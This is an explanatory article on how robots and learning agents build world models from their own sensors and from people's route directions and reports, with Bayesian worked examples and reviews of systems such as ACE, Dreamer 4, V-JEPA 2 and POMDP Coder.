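# How learning agents build world models from observation and human testimony when the information is unreliable

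## The problem: learning about a place from sensors and from people

A robot that has to act in an unfamiliar place can learn about it by measuring its surroundings and by asking people. The Autonomous City Explorer (ACE), a wheeled robot from the Technische Universität München, did both. It had no map or satellite positioning and had to get from the university campus to Marienplatz, Munich's central square, about 1.5 km away, by asking passers-by for directions. Bauer, Klasing and colleagues (2009) reported in *The Autonomous City Explorer* that it reached the square.

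Bauer (2010), one of the robot's builders, later gave a fuller account in her doctoral dissertation, *Extraction of Probabilistic Route Information Representations from Human-Robot Dialogs*. She reports that the journey took five hours and that 38 people dealt with the robot for an average of a minute and a half each, or a little under an hour of conversation in total. Many of them had stopped the robot out of curiosity. A news item, *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (2009), mentions 21 onlookers in one busy pedestrian area. Five hours is therefore a poor guide to how long such a trip needs to take.

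ACE typically began by introducing itself through a loudspeaker and asking the person to point the way. The person then entered any further turns on a touch screen, because speech recognition did not work reliably in street noise. The robot used the answers to build what Bauer calls a route graph, with a node for each intersection and an edge for each stretch between two intersections. As ACE drove, it updated the graph's distances and directions with its own sensor measurements. The graph therefore combined people's directions for the route ahead with the robot's measurements of the route it had already driven.

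One passer-by sent ACE in the wrong direction. According to *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions*, it kept going until it met an obstacle and had to ask again, and the next person corrected it. Bauer attributes the episode to ACE's design, which treated the latest directions as the most reliable and never compared them with what earlier people had said. The dialogue program had one check, on distance. If someone's estimate of the distance to the square was no shorter than the previous one, the robot asked whether they were sure. It had no comparable check for directions. One known mistake in 38 encounters should not be treated as an error rate, because some of those people were mainly curious and a mediocre direction that still led roughly towards the square would have gone unnoticed.

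ACE's successor was IURO, the Interactive Urban Robot, which had an expressive face and could take spoken answers. *The Interactive Urban Robot* (Weiss, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) describes its final field trial, in which it made six runs through central Munich, ran for more than 24 hours in total, and interacted with about 100 pedestrians. Only 36 of the interactions included a full route dialogue, so roughly two in three ended without a complete set of directions. According to the Reuters story *GERMANY* (2012), IURO could follow up to five steps of directions and asked another bystander for confirmation when it seemed to have arrived. Its developers told Reuters that it would always reach its destination eventually, as long as nobody had deliberately given it false advice. That is a large exception, and the story gives no success rate to support the claim.

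Both robots are now outdated. *WayTrace* (2026) describes a sidewalk robot steered by a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images and text. The model receives the next Google Maps instruction and a satellite map marked with the robot's position and planned route, then picks one short driving command. A robot with this equipment has little need to ask people for directions.

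A robot may still need to ask people about things that no map shows. Bauer wrote in 2010 that robots would have gaps in their map knowledge even with internet access and GPS. According to the project description of IURO on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, prior knowledge never suffices because situations change, and people are a rich source for the rest. The inside of a building is one example. The robot in *The Amazing Race TM* (2020) enters a building it has no map of, finds a person, interprets that person's directions and builds its own map by detecting doors and reading text. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) drove a remotely operated robot around two university buildings, where 111 people gave it directions to places between 2 and 20 metres away. The team wanted to learn how people phrase directions, so it did not check whether the directions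 were right. The study therefore leaves open how often such directions are right, which is what a robot acting on them would most need to know.

### Terms

An *embodied agent* is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated environment. Its *world model* is its internal account of that environment and how it changes, which it uses to predict and plan. ACE's route graph is a very small world model that contains a layout but little about change. Huey, a robot in the early mapping paper *Reducing Uncertainty in Navigation and Exploration* (2013), built a similar graph indoors, with uninterrupted corridors as edges and junctions as nodes.

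Such agents work under *partial observability*, which means their sensors never measure the whole state of the environment at once. A laser scanner measures only as far as the first wall, and a camera in the lobby doesn't show the second floor. Several possible states of the world usually fit everything the agent has sensed so far, so the agent has to weigh them against each other. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to those states, or to the possible rules by which the environment works. This technical term doesn't imply that a machine has convictions.

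*Testimony* is what a person says or writes about the environment, offered as true. A single such statement is a *report*, and the person or text it comes from is a *source*. People also influence agents in other ways, which are easy to confuse with testimony:

- An instruction, such as "take the long corridor", tells the agent what to do. The agent can follow it or fail to, but the instruction itself is neither true nor false.
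- In a demonstration, someone performs the task, for instance by walking the route while the robot records it.
- A reward is a score for the agent's behaviour. It grades what the agent did without describing the place in which the agent did it.

All of these carry some information about the environment. Someone who orders a robot into the long corridor may well have seen a ladder in the short one. But the agent has to guess the person's reasons to infer that, whereas a report states the fact directly and can be false.

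Route directions are hard to classify as either instructions or testimony. "Turn left at the lights" has the grammar of an instruction, but a passer-by who says it to a lost robot is also making a claim about where Marienplatz lies, so such directions count as testimony. The claim can be wrong, as ACE's detour showed. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017) treats similar sentences as commands. The robot works out which objects and places the words refer to, follows the directions step by step, and explores any area its map doesn't cover. It is uncertain about what the words mean and what the unexplored space contains. With testimony, a robot is also uncertain whether the speaker has the facts right.

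### Two corridors and a receptionist

A small invented case shows how an agent can use a report that may be wrong. A delivery robot in an office building has two routes to its destination. The short corridor takes 4 minutes if it is open and 20 if something blocks it, since the robot then has to turn round and come back. The long corridor always takes 10. From past trips the robot gives a blockage a probability of 0.2. That is its *prior* probability, the one it holds before any new evidence comes in. The expected time by the short corridor is

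0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 minutes,

which beats 10, so without further information the robot should go the short way.

The robot could also go and look. *Reducing Uncertainty in Navigation and Exploration* notes that trying a second route may teach the robot something useful for later, but may also delay the errand. Asking is quicker, and the receptionist at the front desk says the corridor is blocked. She has an *accuracy* of 80%, where accuracy means the probability that a source's report is true, given that the source answers. We assume for now that she is equally good at recognising an open corridor and a blocked one.

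Bayes' rule gives the effect of her report on the robot's belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood* of a report is its probability if a given hypothesis about the world were true. The likelihood ratio here is the probability that the receptionist says "blocked" when there is a blockage, divided by the probability that she says it when there is none. The more familiar form of the rule, P(blocked | report) = P(report | blocked) × P(blocked) / P(report), gives the same result. Dividing this equation by the matching one for "open" cancels P(report), so the robot never has to work out how often the receptionist says "blocked" overall.

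The odds before the report are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5.

When the receptionist says the corridor is blocked, she is right half the time, though many people expect 80%. Out of 100 mornings, the corridor is blocked on 20, and she correctly reports 16 of those blockages. It is open on the other 80, and she wrongly reports a blockage on a fifth of them, which is also 16. So she says "blocked" on 32 mornings and is right on 16. Her accuracy over all mornings is still 80%, but it is lower on the mornings when she reports something uncommon.

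This changes the route. At a probability of 0.5, the short corridor has an expected time of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 minutes, so the long one is now faster. If she had said "open", the same rule would have divided the odds by 4, giving odds of 1 to 16.

| What the receptionist says | Probability of a blockage | Expected time, short corridor | Time, long corridor | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
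| Nothing | 0.20 | 7.2 min | 10 min | Short |
| "Blocked" | 0.50 | 12 min | 10 min | Long |
| "Open" | 0.06 | 4.9 min | 10 min | Short |

The two routes take equally long on average when the probability of a blockage is 0.375. A "blocked" report raises the probability above that level only if the source's accuracy is above about 71%. If a visitor who is 60% accurate reports a blockage, the probability rises only to 0.27. The short corridor still takes 8.4 minutes on average, so the robot should keep to it. A robot with ACE's rule of following the latest directions would turn away on the visitor's word just as it would on the receptionist's, and would lose more than a minute and a half on average each time. It would also not observe the short corridor, so a false report could remain uncorrected after the trip.

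The assumption that the receptionist is equally accurate in both conditions matters, because a single accuracy figure is not enough to calculate how much the robot should change its belief. A colleague who says "open" every morning without looking up would also be right 80% of the time, since the corridor is open on 80 mornings in 100. But he is just as likely to say "open" when the corridor is closed, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the robot's belief should not change. The robot needs to know how probable each answer is in each condition, and getting those likelihoods from ordinary speech is a separate problem.

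### How a report can fail

Reports go wrong in several ways, and most of them do not behave like the independent one-in-five slip of the example.

Random error is the simple case, in which the receptionist mixes up two corridors today but would probably get them right tomorrow. With shared bias, many people make the same mistake for the same reason, such as having read the same outdated notice. An omission leaves out something the robot needed, as when the receptionist mentions the ladder in the corridor but forgets the locked door behind it. A stale report was true when the speaker last looked but no longer is. An ambiguous report fits more than one state of the world. For example, the meaning of "the corridor on the left" depends on which way the speaker is facing. Deception is a false or misleading report from someone who wants the robot to be wrong.

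Research on route directions provides evidence for several of these. Reviewing earlier studies of spatial memory, Bauer notes that people tend to remember their surroundings as a grid of straight lines and right angles, and that they overestimate short and long distances but underestimate medium ones. Because people share these biases, a robot that asks ten people how far it is to the station and averages their answers will remove much of the random error but keep most of the common distortion.

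"Left" is ambiguous when a robot and a person face each other, because one's left is the other's right. ACE avoided this problem by first asking the person to point, which gave both a common starting direction. Liang and colleagues' analysis has a separate category for gestures that clarify otherwise ambiguous speech, so a system that records only the words could lose part of the report.

Listeners also introduce errors. In a later experiment, Bauer had people type directions to a simulated robot, then asked 20 doctoral students to trace two of the described routes each on a city map. Only 24 of the 40 tracings ended at the goal. Her dialogue program, working from the same descriptions, reached it in 11. Some of the failures must come from the people who wrote the directions, but the difference between 24 and 11 comes from how the program interpreted them.

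Misreadings like these make a source less accurate for the robot. If the delivery robot mistakes "open" for "blocked", or the reverse, in one exchange out of five, the accuracy of the receptionist's answers as the robot understands them drops from 80% to 68%. A "blocked" report then raises the probability of a blockage to only 0.35, so the short corridor is again the better choice.

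## Building the model from the agent's own observations

The delivery robot applied Bayes' rule once, to a single report. With its own sensors it has to apply the rule over and over, because readings keep arriving and the building changes between them. The standard procedure is the *Bayes filter*, a loop of four steps:

1. Predict: the robot works out how the world may have changed since the last reading, partly through its own actions.
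2. Observe: it takes a new reading.
3. Reweight: it multiplies the probability of each possible state by the likelihood of that reading in that state.
4. Normalise: it divides the results by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

In symbols, let b(s) be the belief in state s, a the robot's latest action and o the new observation. The belief in each possible new state s′ is then

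b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o)

The sum over old states gives the prediction, P(o | s′) reweights it, and dividing by P(o) makes the probabilities sum to one. The filter therefore needs a *transition model*, P(s′ | s, a), for how the world changes, and an *observation model*, P(o | s′), for how readings depend on the state.

Suppose the robot can check the short corridor from a distance with a sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether the corridor is open or blocked. The prior probability of a blockage is still 0.2, and the sensor reads "blocked".

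| | Blocked | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the reading | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood of a "blocked" reading | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| After division by the sum, 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

A second "blocked" reading raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.95 if its errors are independent of the first one's. The odds start at 1 to 4, rise to 9 to 4 after the first reading, and reach 81 to 4 after the second. The second reading doesn't change the robot's route. The robot already goes the long way after the first, because at 0.69 the short corridor takes about 15 minutes on average.

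The prediction step changed nothing in this example because the readings came one straight after the other. Suppose instead that an hour passes between them, in which a blockage clears with probability 0.3 and a new one appears in an open corridor with probability 0.05. The prediction step then lowers the belief that the corridor is blocked from 0.69 to 0.50 (0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.05), and the second reading raises it to 0.90. A robot that skips the prediction step treats the hour-old reading as if it were new.

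Exact filtering works only for small problems. Twenty corridors that can each be open or blocked give more than a million combinations. For quantities such as the robot's position, the *Kalman filter* stores just a best estimate and a spread, which is exact if the world changes linearly and all errors follow a bell curve. A *particle filter* holds a large set of guesses about the state, moves each one according to the transition model, and keeps more copies of those that fit the latest reading. The share of guesses in a given state approximates that state's probability. If no guess matches the true state, the filter cannot recover it from later readings unless the program adds new guesses.

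### Maps and state estimates

The filter takes its two models as given, but a robot in a new building has to learn at least part of them. The oldest way is to fix the model's form in advance and fill it in from measurements. An *occupancy grid*, for instance, divides the floor into cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. Each laser scan updates the cells the beam crosses.

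One drive through a building, or one scan, can be enough to build a model. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) scanned an empty room to prepare a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to look for an apple there. From the scan they built a grid of areas the robot could not enter and a graph of which objects stood on which. The robot used printed markers around the room to determine its position.

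The uncertainty in such a map is easy to read because every cell or corridor has its own number. But the map can represent only what its designer provided for. A grid of solid and empty cells, for example, cannot record that the cleaners close the short corridor every Tuesday.

### Neural models that predict in a compressed space

There are too many possible camera images to list each one as a separate state. Neural world models therefore compress each image into a shorter code, the *latent state*, and learn to predict the next code from the current one and the agent's action. The best-known series of these models is Dreamer, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues. A Dreamer agent trains on its own model's predictions, so it can try many courses of action without carrying them out.

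The third version of Dreamer still needed a lot of real trial and error to train its model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that all its agents found diamonds in the video game Minecraft within 100 million steps of play, without any human examples. Most owners of a physical robot would not let it experiment for that long.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on recordings of people playing Minecraft, without letting it play the game while learning. The recordings covered 2,541 hours and included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7%. Experienced human players need around 20 minutes to get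 a diamond.

A second test checked the world model more directly. A person tried to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside the model's simulation of the game. The simulation worked well enough for 14 of them, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. Most of the training video did not need action labels. Labeling the actions in only 100 of the 2,541 hours gave 85% of the improvement from labeling all of them on one measure of image similarity, and 100% on another.

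However, Dreamer 4 predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds of video. A delivery robot with such a model would need a separate memory to remember the blockage it saw a minute ago.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns mostly from video in which no robot appears. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a code for the missing parts. Because the network doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from generative to predictive learning. The researchers then added a second network, which learned the effects of actions from under 62 hours of robot-arm video. To plan, the robot tries out many possible actions in the model, picks those whose predicted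 result is closest to a picture of the goal, carries out the first one, and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. It always reached a target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. Surprisingly, the longer task went better, even though it includes a grasp. The extra pictures of intermediate goals may have helped, but with ten trials per task in each laboratory, chance could also account for some of the difference. Planning took 16 seconds per action. Cosmos, a video-generating model, took 4 minutes per action in the same kind of test and never completed the pick-and-place task.

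Language models can also serve as world models for text environments. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters predicted the next state of a simulated household correctly over 99% of the time after training on recorded interactions. In a text adventure, they were right about 70% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 recorded attempts in the structured environments, but kept improving up to 70,000 in a simulated shop. Plans made in the simulated shop worked only about 70% as well in the real shop as plans made there directly. When the researchers started each simulation from real observations, this rose to nearly 100%, which suggests that much of the error came from the starting point.

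These neural models represent uncertainty in different ways. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design in the Dreamer line before version 4. One network gives probabilities for the next latent state, and another revises them once the next image arrives. This resembles the filter's predict and reweight steps, but learned networks replace Bayes' rule, so the probabilities are not guaranteed to be right. Dreamer 4 generates each new frame from random noise, so a user can run it several times to see how much the results differ. V-JEPA 2's action model predicts a single code with no probability attached.

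### Models written as programs

A third approach is to write the model as a short program. The program usually represents a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which combines the transition and observation models of the Bayes filter with a starting belief and a reward for each outcome. In a standard toy example, one door hides a tiger and another hides a treasure. The agent can open a door or listen first, and listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. An observation model for listening takes a few lines of code.

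Writing such programs by hand is slow. Curtis and colleagues built POMDP Coder, a system in which a language model writes them. The model receives ten human demonstrations and a description of the possible states, actions and observations, and proposes code for each part of the POMDP. The system runs the code to find recorded events that the program could never produce, and gives those events to the language model so it can repair the code. The system then acts, using a particle filter to track its belief, and adds each new episode to the data for the next round of repairs.

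In simulated grid worlds, this approach did at least as well as every alternative the researchers tried, including asking the language model directly for the next action. The results of the apple search were less dramatic. POMDP Coder learned from the demonstrations what kind of furniture the apple would be on, so it had less to search. But a hand-written program that assumed the apple could be anywhere found it in eight of ten runs in the large room and all ten in the small one, where the learned model could therefore only save time.

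The system's scoring method is a bigger concern for an agent that has to weigh uncertain evidence. The score is the share of recorded events to which a program gives any probability above zero. A program in which listening is right 60% of the time would therefore score the same as the correct program, in which it is right 85% of the time. In the corridor example, the same mistake would lead the robot to give the 90% accurate sensor no more weight than the 60% accurate visitor. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the score indirectly favours distributions that are too broad. A builder who uses such programs to weigh evidence should estimate the probabilities separately, from counts.

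### Choosing a form

| Form | What it learns | Data in the examples | How it represents uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map or state estimate | Layout, positions, which routes are open | One scan or drive | A probability per cell or route, a spread, or a set of guesses |
| Dreamer 4 | How images change with actions | 2,541 hours of play | Differences between repeated predictions |
| V-JEPA 2 | How video codes change with actions | Over 1 million hours of video, under 62 hours of robot video | None in the action model |
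| POMDP Coder | Rules, sensor behaviour, likely starting states | Ten demonstrations, then its own episodes | Probabilities in the code and a set of guesses |

A map with a probability for each corridor is the sensible core of the delivery robot's model. It needs little data, and a statement such as "the short corridor is blocked" refers to one number in it, whereas no single number in a neural network's latent state corresponds to that statement. Neural models do better where the physics is hard to write down, as in gripping a cup. Programs suit places with regular rules, provided someone can specify the states in advance. A robot can also combine these forms. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) suggests joining a neural representation of the scene to a physical simulation as one way to prevent false predictions.

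### Why observation cannot simply settle disputes

The robot's own observations are often the best evidence it has for judging whether a person was right, but they can also be wrong, and some of the errors are hard to detect using only those observations.

Repeated readings are often less independent than they seem. The figure of 0.95 for two "blocked" readings is correct only if their errors are independent. Suppose that half of the sensor's false alarms come from sunlight on a glass door, which on 5% of mornings makes every reading of an open corridor "blocked". The sensor is still right 90% of the time, but the probability of two "blocked" readings in an open corridor is now about 0.053 instead of 0.01, so the belief that the corridor is blocked rises only to 0.79.

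This affects how the robot judges people. If the receptionist, who is 80% accurate, says that the corridor is open, a robot that assumes its readings are independent puts the probability of a blockage at 0.84 and concludes that she is probably wrong. A robot that allows for the sunlight puts it at 0.49 and has no reason to think she is wrong.

V-JEPA 2 has to infer which way "left" or "forward" is for the arm from a single uncalibrated camera, often with the arm's base out of view. An error in direction distorts every prediction made from that camera position, however many frames the camera takes. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

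An agent also learns only about what it does and where it goes. When Curtis and colleagues limited POMDP Coder to the human demonstrations, it walked into lava, because no demonstrator had done so and so its program had no rule that lava kills. When they gave it only its own experience, it often failed to learn what a key was for, because it rarely used one by chance. Similarly, if a warning keeps the delivery robot out of a corridor, the robot learns nothing about that corridor from its own observations.

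More observation does not always help. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a Dreamer 4-type model on 427 hours of video from simulated tasks and then tested it on ten new tasks. Random actions scored 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, and planning with the pretrained model scored 0.276. Further training on 50 recordings per task raised the planning score to 0.362 when the recordings came from human players, but lowered it to 0.228 when they came from random actions. The figures are rough because each task had only three test runs, but the gap suggests that what the agent does while collecting data matters.

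Neural models can make plausible but false predictions about situations outside their training data. In one of Hansen and Wang's examples, the model receives an image of a maze it has never seen and reproduces it with the agent and goal in the right places, but with the walls of a maze from its training data. All later predictions then start from the wrong maze. Similarly, a robot's model might fill in a familiar open corridor where the camera shows a new partition. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* points out that such errors can compound, because a false prediction leads to a bad action that takes the robot somewhere still less familiar, where the next prediction is worse.

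*DreamTrue* (2026) indicates how common these errors can be. It tests a robot video model on actions that differ from the recorded ones. Faults in how the robot and objects interacted appeared in 48.12% of the model's results before extra training and 6.25% afterwards. The improved model leaves an object on the table when the gripper misses it. However, the extra training rewarded the same qualities the test measures, so other kinds of fault may have decreased less.

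### Measuring how much the model has seen

The obvious safeguard is to have the model flag its own weak spots, but the usual measures can miss them. Wen and colleagues explain why with a simple count. They define the *doubt* of a prediction as

u = W / (W + S)

where S is the amount of evidence behind the prediction and W is a fixed weight for the prior, set to 2. A standard Dreamer model mixes 1% of pure guesswork into every prediction. This amounts to a constant doubt of 0.01, and so to S = 198. The model thus treats every prediction as if it rested on 198 observations, including predictions about actions it has never tried in that situation.

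In the corridor, too, a robot that met one blockage in five trips and a robot that met 100 in 500 have both observed a blockage rate of 20%, but the formula gives the first a doubt of 0.29 and the second 0.004. A blockage on the next trip should change the first robot's estimate considerably and the second's hardly at all. A robot that has stored only the figure 0.2 cannot determine how much to change its estimate.

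Wen and colleagues' model, LucidWM, learns how much evidence it has for each combination of state and action. It also multiplies trust along a chain of predictions, so after ten steps with a doubt of 0.1 each, trust falls below 0.4. In their tests, it raised an alarm before each of 20 falls. A common alternative, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, gave no warning of any of them. In a navigation task, acting on the trust score cut the journey from 362 steps to 190, but this result comes from a single case study and needs repeating on other tasks.

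Hansen and Wang had success with simpler signals, such as how much a prediction varies when the model repeats it with different random noise. Three such signals each had a correlation with the actual error of about 0.80 in absolute value. However, they measured this only in simulation, on new recordings of tasks the model had trained on. They leave open whether it holds for real robots with noisy sensors.

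*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of a failure that would be hard to detect with such signals. It studied Dreamer models with an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Disagreement picked up local gaps in the data but not the error that builds up over a long chain of predictions. The chains tended to drift back towards familiar situations, where the networks agreed with each other even though their predictions no longer matched the real environment. LucidWM's running product should help if some step in the chain lowered trust, because later confident steps cannot raise it again, but it would not help if every step looked familiar.

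An agent warned that its model may be wrong must still decide how to respond. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares its method with UNISafe, which treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe. UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but in a task with a robot arm near a vase, it classed so many states as unfamiliar that the robot stalled. The paper's own method estimates the model's error from incoming observations, which let the arm draw back from the vase and continue. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* still describes measuring uncertainty in world models as a young area, and a builder should not rely on any one of these signals.

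### What the robot needs before it listens to people

Before a builder adds reports to the model, the robot needs an explicit measure of its uncertainty about each corridor: a probability and a record of how much evidence supports it. The probability is the prior that Bayes' rule updates when a report arrives. Without the record of evidence, the robot may use a guess about a corridor it has never entered to overrule someone who has just walked through it.

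The robot also needs a log of observations. Each entry should hold the raw reading, the time and place, the sensor, and what the robot was doing. The log should keep measurements apart from anything the model predicted or filled in, or the robot could later mistake its own guess for confirmation. POMDP Coder depends on such records to repair its model, but it also assumes that the true states become known after each episode, and most robots don't get that information.

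A log allows the robot to correct old conclusions. If it learns about the sunlight on the glass door, it can go back to the two readings and lower its estimate from 0.95 to 0.79. If it has kept only the final estimate, it cannot tell how much of that number came from the faulty sensor and how much from anything people said.

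## Turning what people say into evidence

The receptionist's answer was easy to use because it was one of two words, and the robot already knew how often each would be right. People usually say something like "I think there's a ladder down by the fire door". To use that sentence in Bayes' rule, the robot needs to know how likely someone would be to say it if the corridor were blocked, and how likely if it were open. Researchers have dealt with this problem in three ways.

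- **A reading of the world.** The person counts as a sensor, and the robot uses the probability of the words in each state of the world. This usually assumes that the sentence is true and that only its wording is vague.
- **Evidence of what the speaker believes.** The robot uses a *speaker model*, a model of what a person who holds a given belief would say. This assumes that the speaker is trying to inform the listener. Whether the belief is correct is a separate assumption.
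- **One more input to a predictor.** A neural network receives the words together with images and actions, and training finds whatever use of the words improves its predictions. Nobody writes down an assumption about truthfulness. The network relies on text roughly as far as text was reliable in its training data.

One formula connects the sensor view with the speaker view:

P(words | world) = Σ P(words | belief) × P(belief | world)

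The sum runs over the beliefs the speaker might hold. P(words | belief) describes how people talk, and P(belief | world) describes how well they know the place. Most of the work below models only how people talk.

### People as sensors

Suppose the delivery robot has to collect a trolley that is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 15 metres from a door, and a colleague says it is "near the door". If a builder has asked many people whether "near" fits each distance, the share who said yes for each distance can serve as the likelihood.

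| Distance from the door | Belief before | Share who accept "near" | Belief after | Belief after, if she may mean another trolley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 5 m | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 15 m | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The last column includes a one-in-five chance that the colleague means a different trolley, in which case her words carry no information about this one. Including this chance triples the probability of the farthest spot.

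Robotics researchers have built such human-sensor models for well over a decade. Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) review the earlier versions in *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*. In 2013, Ahmed, Sample and Campbell fitted theirs to human-labelled data. Later models adapted the likelihood to the shape of the landmark, since "near" covers a different area around a long building than around a kiosk. Experts still had to specify how shape and meaning were related. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from which a phrase such as "in front of" should be judged, but still used hand-written equations for the probabilities.

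Sitdhipol and colleagues replaced the equations too, with a network that takes a map image, a landmark and a phrase, and outputs the probability that the phrase fits a given location. The data came from 56 online workers, who judged whether phrases such as "next to" fit marked locations on maps of places in Bangkok and Washington. On map regions held back from training, the network predicted these judgments about as well as the expert rules. Its average error score was 0.384, compared with 0.387 for the rules and 1.015 for random guessing. It made fewer very bad predictions than the rules did. Unlike the rules, it also captured that people judge distance from small buildings with wings by the overall outline, ignoring the gaps between the wings.

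The team then ran 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag. A person watched security cameras that covered part of the map and typed sentences such as "The bag is not in front of Building 8." A language model reduced each sentence to a target, a relation and a landmark. The robot combined this information with readings from its own detector, which was right 80% of the time within 25 metres. It found the bag in an average of 1,054 steps with both sources, compared with 2,021 with the detector alone and 1,804 with the sentences alone.

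This is good evidence that a robot can use vague reports, but not much evidence about how it would handle false ones. When the bag was in a camera's view, the display showed the person exactly where it was, so an honest mistake was unlikely. The team had also removed clearly wrong answers from the network's training data, such as calling a spot far outside a building "within" it. That is reasonable for learning what words mean, but a network trained this way will give most false sentences very little probability.

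It then takes a lot of evidence to outweigh a false sentence. Suppose the sentence is a thousand times as likely if the bag is at the place described as it is if the bag is at its true location. Each detection by the robot multiplies the odds by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), so it needs about five independent detections at the true location to make the two places equally probable (4⁵ = 1,024). Collecting them may take a while, because the robot always heads for the most probable location.

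A subtler problem is that people accept descriptions they would not choose themselves. Most people would agree that a trolley touching the door is near the door, but few would describe it that way, because "at the door" is more exact. Hearing "near the door" should therefore count as slight evidence that the trolley is not touching it. Yes-or-no answers about whether each phrase fits cannot capture this, but a model of which phrases speakers choose could.

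### Adding unseen rooms to the map

A robot can also learn from a spoken description about places its sensors have not reached. Hemachandra, Duvallet and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Models for Following Natural Language Directions in Unknown Environments*, gave a voice-controlled wheelchair the command "go to the kitchen that is down the hallway" in a building it had no map of. The command includes testimony that there is a kitchen down the hallway, which the researchers treat as a reading from "an additional, albeit noisy, sensor".

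Their system is a particle filter in which each guess is a whole map:

1. A language-understanding model extracts room types and spatial relations from the sentence.
2. For each candidate map, the program draws at random, according to the probabilities, whether "the kitchen" is a room already on the map or a new one. If it is new, the program adds it at a plausible position.
3. The wheelchair moves, and its sensors extend the map. When it enters a new room, the program considers whether this is the kitchen it had guessed at.
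4. Candidate maps that conflict with what the sensors find lose weight.

Earlier systems had used descriptions only to label areas the robot had already observed, or had added unseen places without keeping several possible maps.

The wheelchair reached the kitchen in every run. It drove an average of 12.6 metres with the description (six runs), 24.9 metres without it (five runs) and 13.1 metres with a complete map (three runs). It took longer with the description than with the map, 122 seconds compared with 62, mostly because the program repeated its calculations whenever new sensor data arrived.

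So a true description can be nearly as good as a map. It is unknown how much a false one would hurt performance, because every run on the wheelchair used the same true sentence, and the robot identified room types from printed tags. The robot should be able to recover to some extent from a false description, since candidate maps with a kitchen in the wrong place lose weight once the wheelchair gets there. However, the program explicitly accounts for invalid readings of a room's type but not for mistakes by the person describing the building.

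Patki, Howard and colleagues (2019) sped up this kind of mapping in *Language-guided Semantic Mapping and Mobile Manipulation in Partially Observable Environments*. Given the command "retrieve the ball inside the box", their robot runs only the object detectors the command calls for, so each candidate map stays small. But this makes the robot's observations depend on what the person said. If the ball is in a drawer, a robot looking only for balls and boxes may drive past the drawer without recording it.

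### How people answer in practice

These systems work best with sentences that name a landmark and a relation to it. In a 2025 field study, Liang and colleagues had a robot ask strangers for directions and analysed 68 exchanges, some with groups. The exchanges indicate how often real answers have that form.

| What the directions contained | Exchanges out of 68 |
|---|---|
| A distance or an angle | 3 |
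| A gesture without which the words were ambiguous | 47 |
| A landmark | 30 |
| Neither a landmark nor such a gesture | 15 |

One answer was just "Yeah, that way," which contains no landmark or relation for a program to extract. Even a named landmark can be ambiguous. One person told the robot to go past "the tables" in a space with several groups of tables, and only the gesture identified the right ones. In the bag search, by contrast, every building had a number on the screen.

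Many people gave the robot no directions. When it showed its human operator's face, 34 of 51 requests led to directions, so availability, the probability that a source answers when asked, was 67%. When it showed a sound wave and spoke in a robotic voice, 34 of 151 requests did, an availability of 23%. The human-sensor models above don't include a likelihood for silence or for "I don't know". Treating a refusal as no evidence is probably safe if people walk off because they dislike robots. It is less safe if people decline because they don't know the way, since those who answer are then better informed, on average, than everyone asked.

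### What a speaker with this belief would say

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that learns video games from playing them and from written advice. Each game is a grid of coloured squares, and the player has to discover what the colours do. The agent's world model is a short program that lists how each kind of object moves, what happens when two of them touch, what scores points and how a player wins or loses. Such a program is called a theory, T. After experience E and a message L, the agent's belief in a theory is

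P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": as in the Bayes filter, the agent still has to normalise the results.

The prior, P(T), favours simple games. It gives any two kinds of object a 25% chance of affecting each other on contact, and each kind a 10% chance of mattering for winning or losing when it dies.

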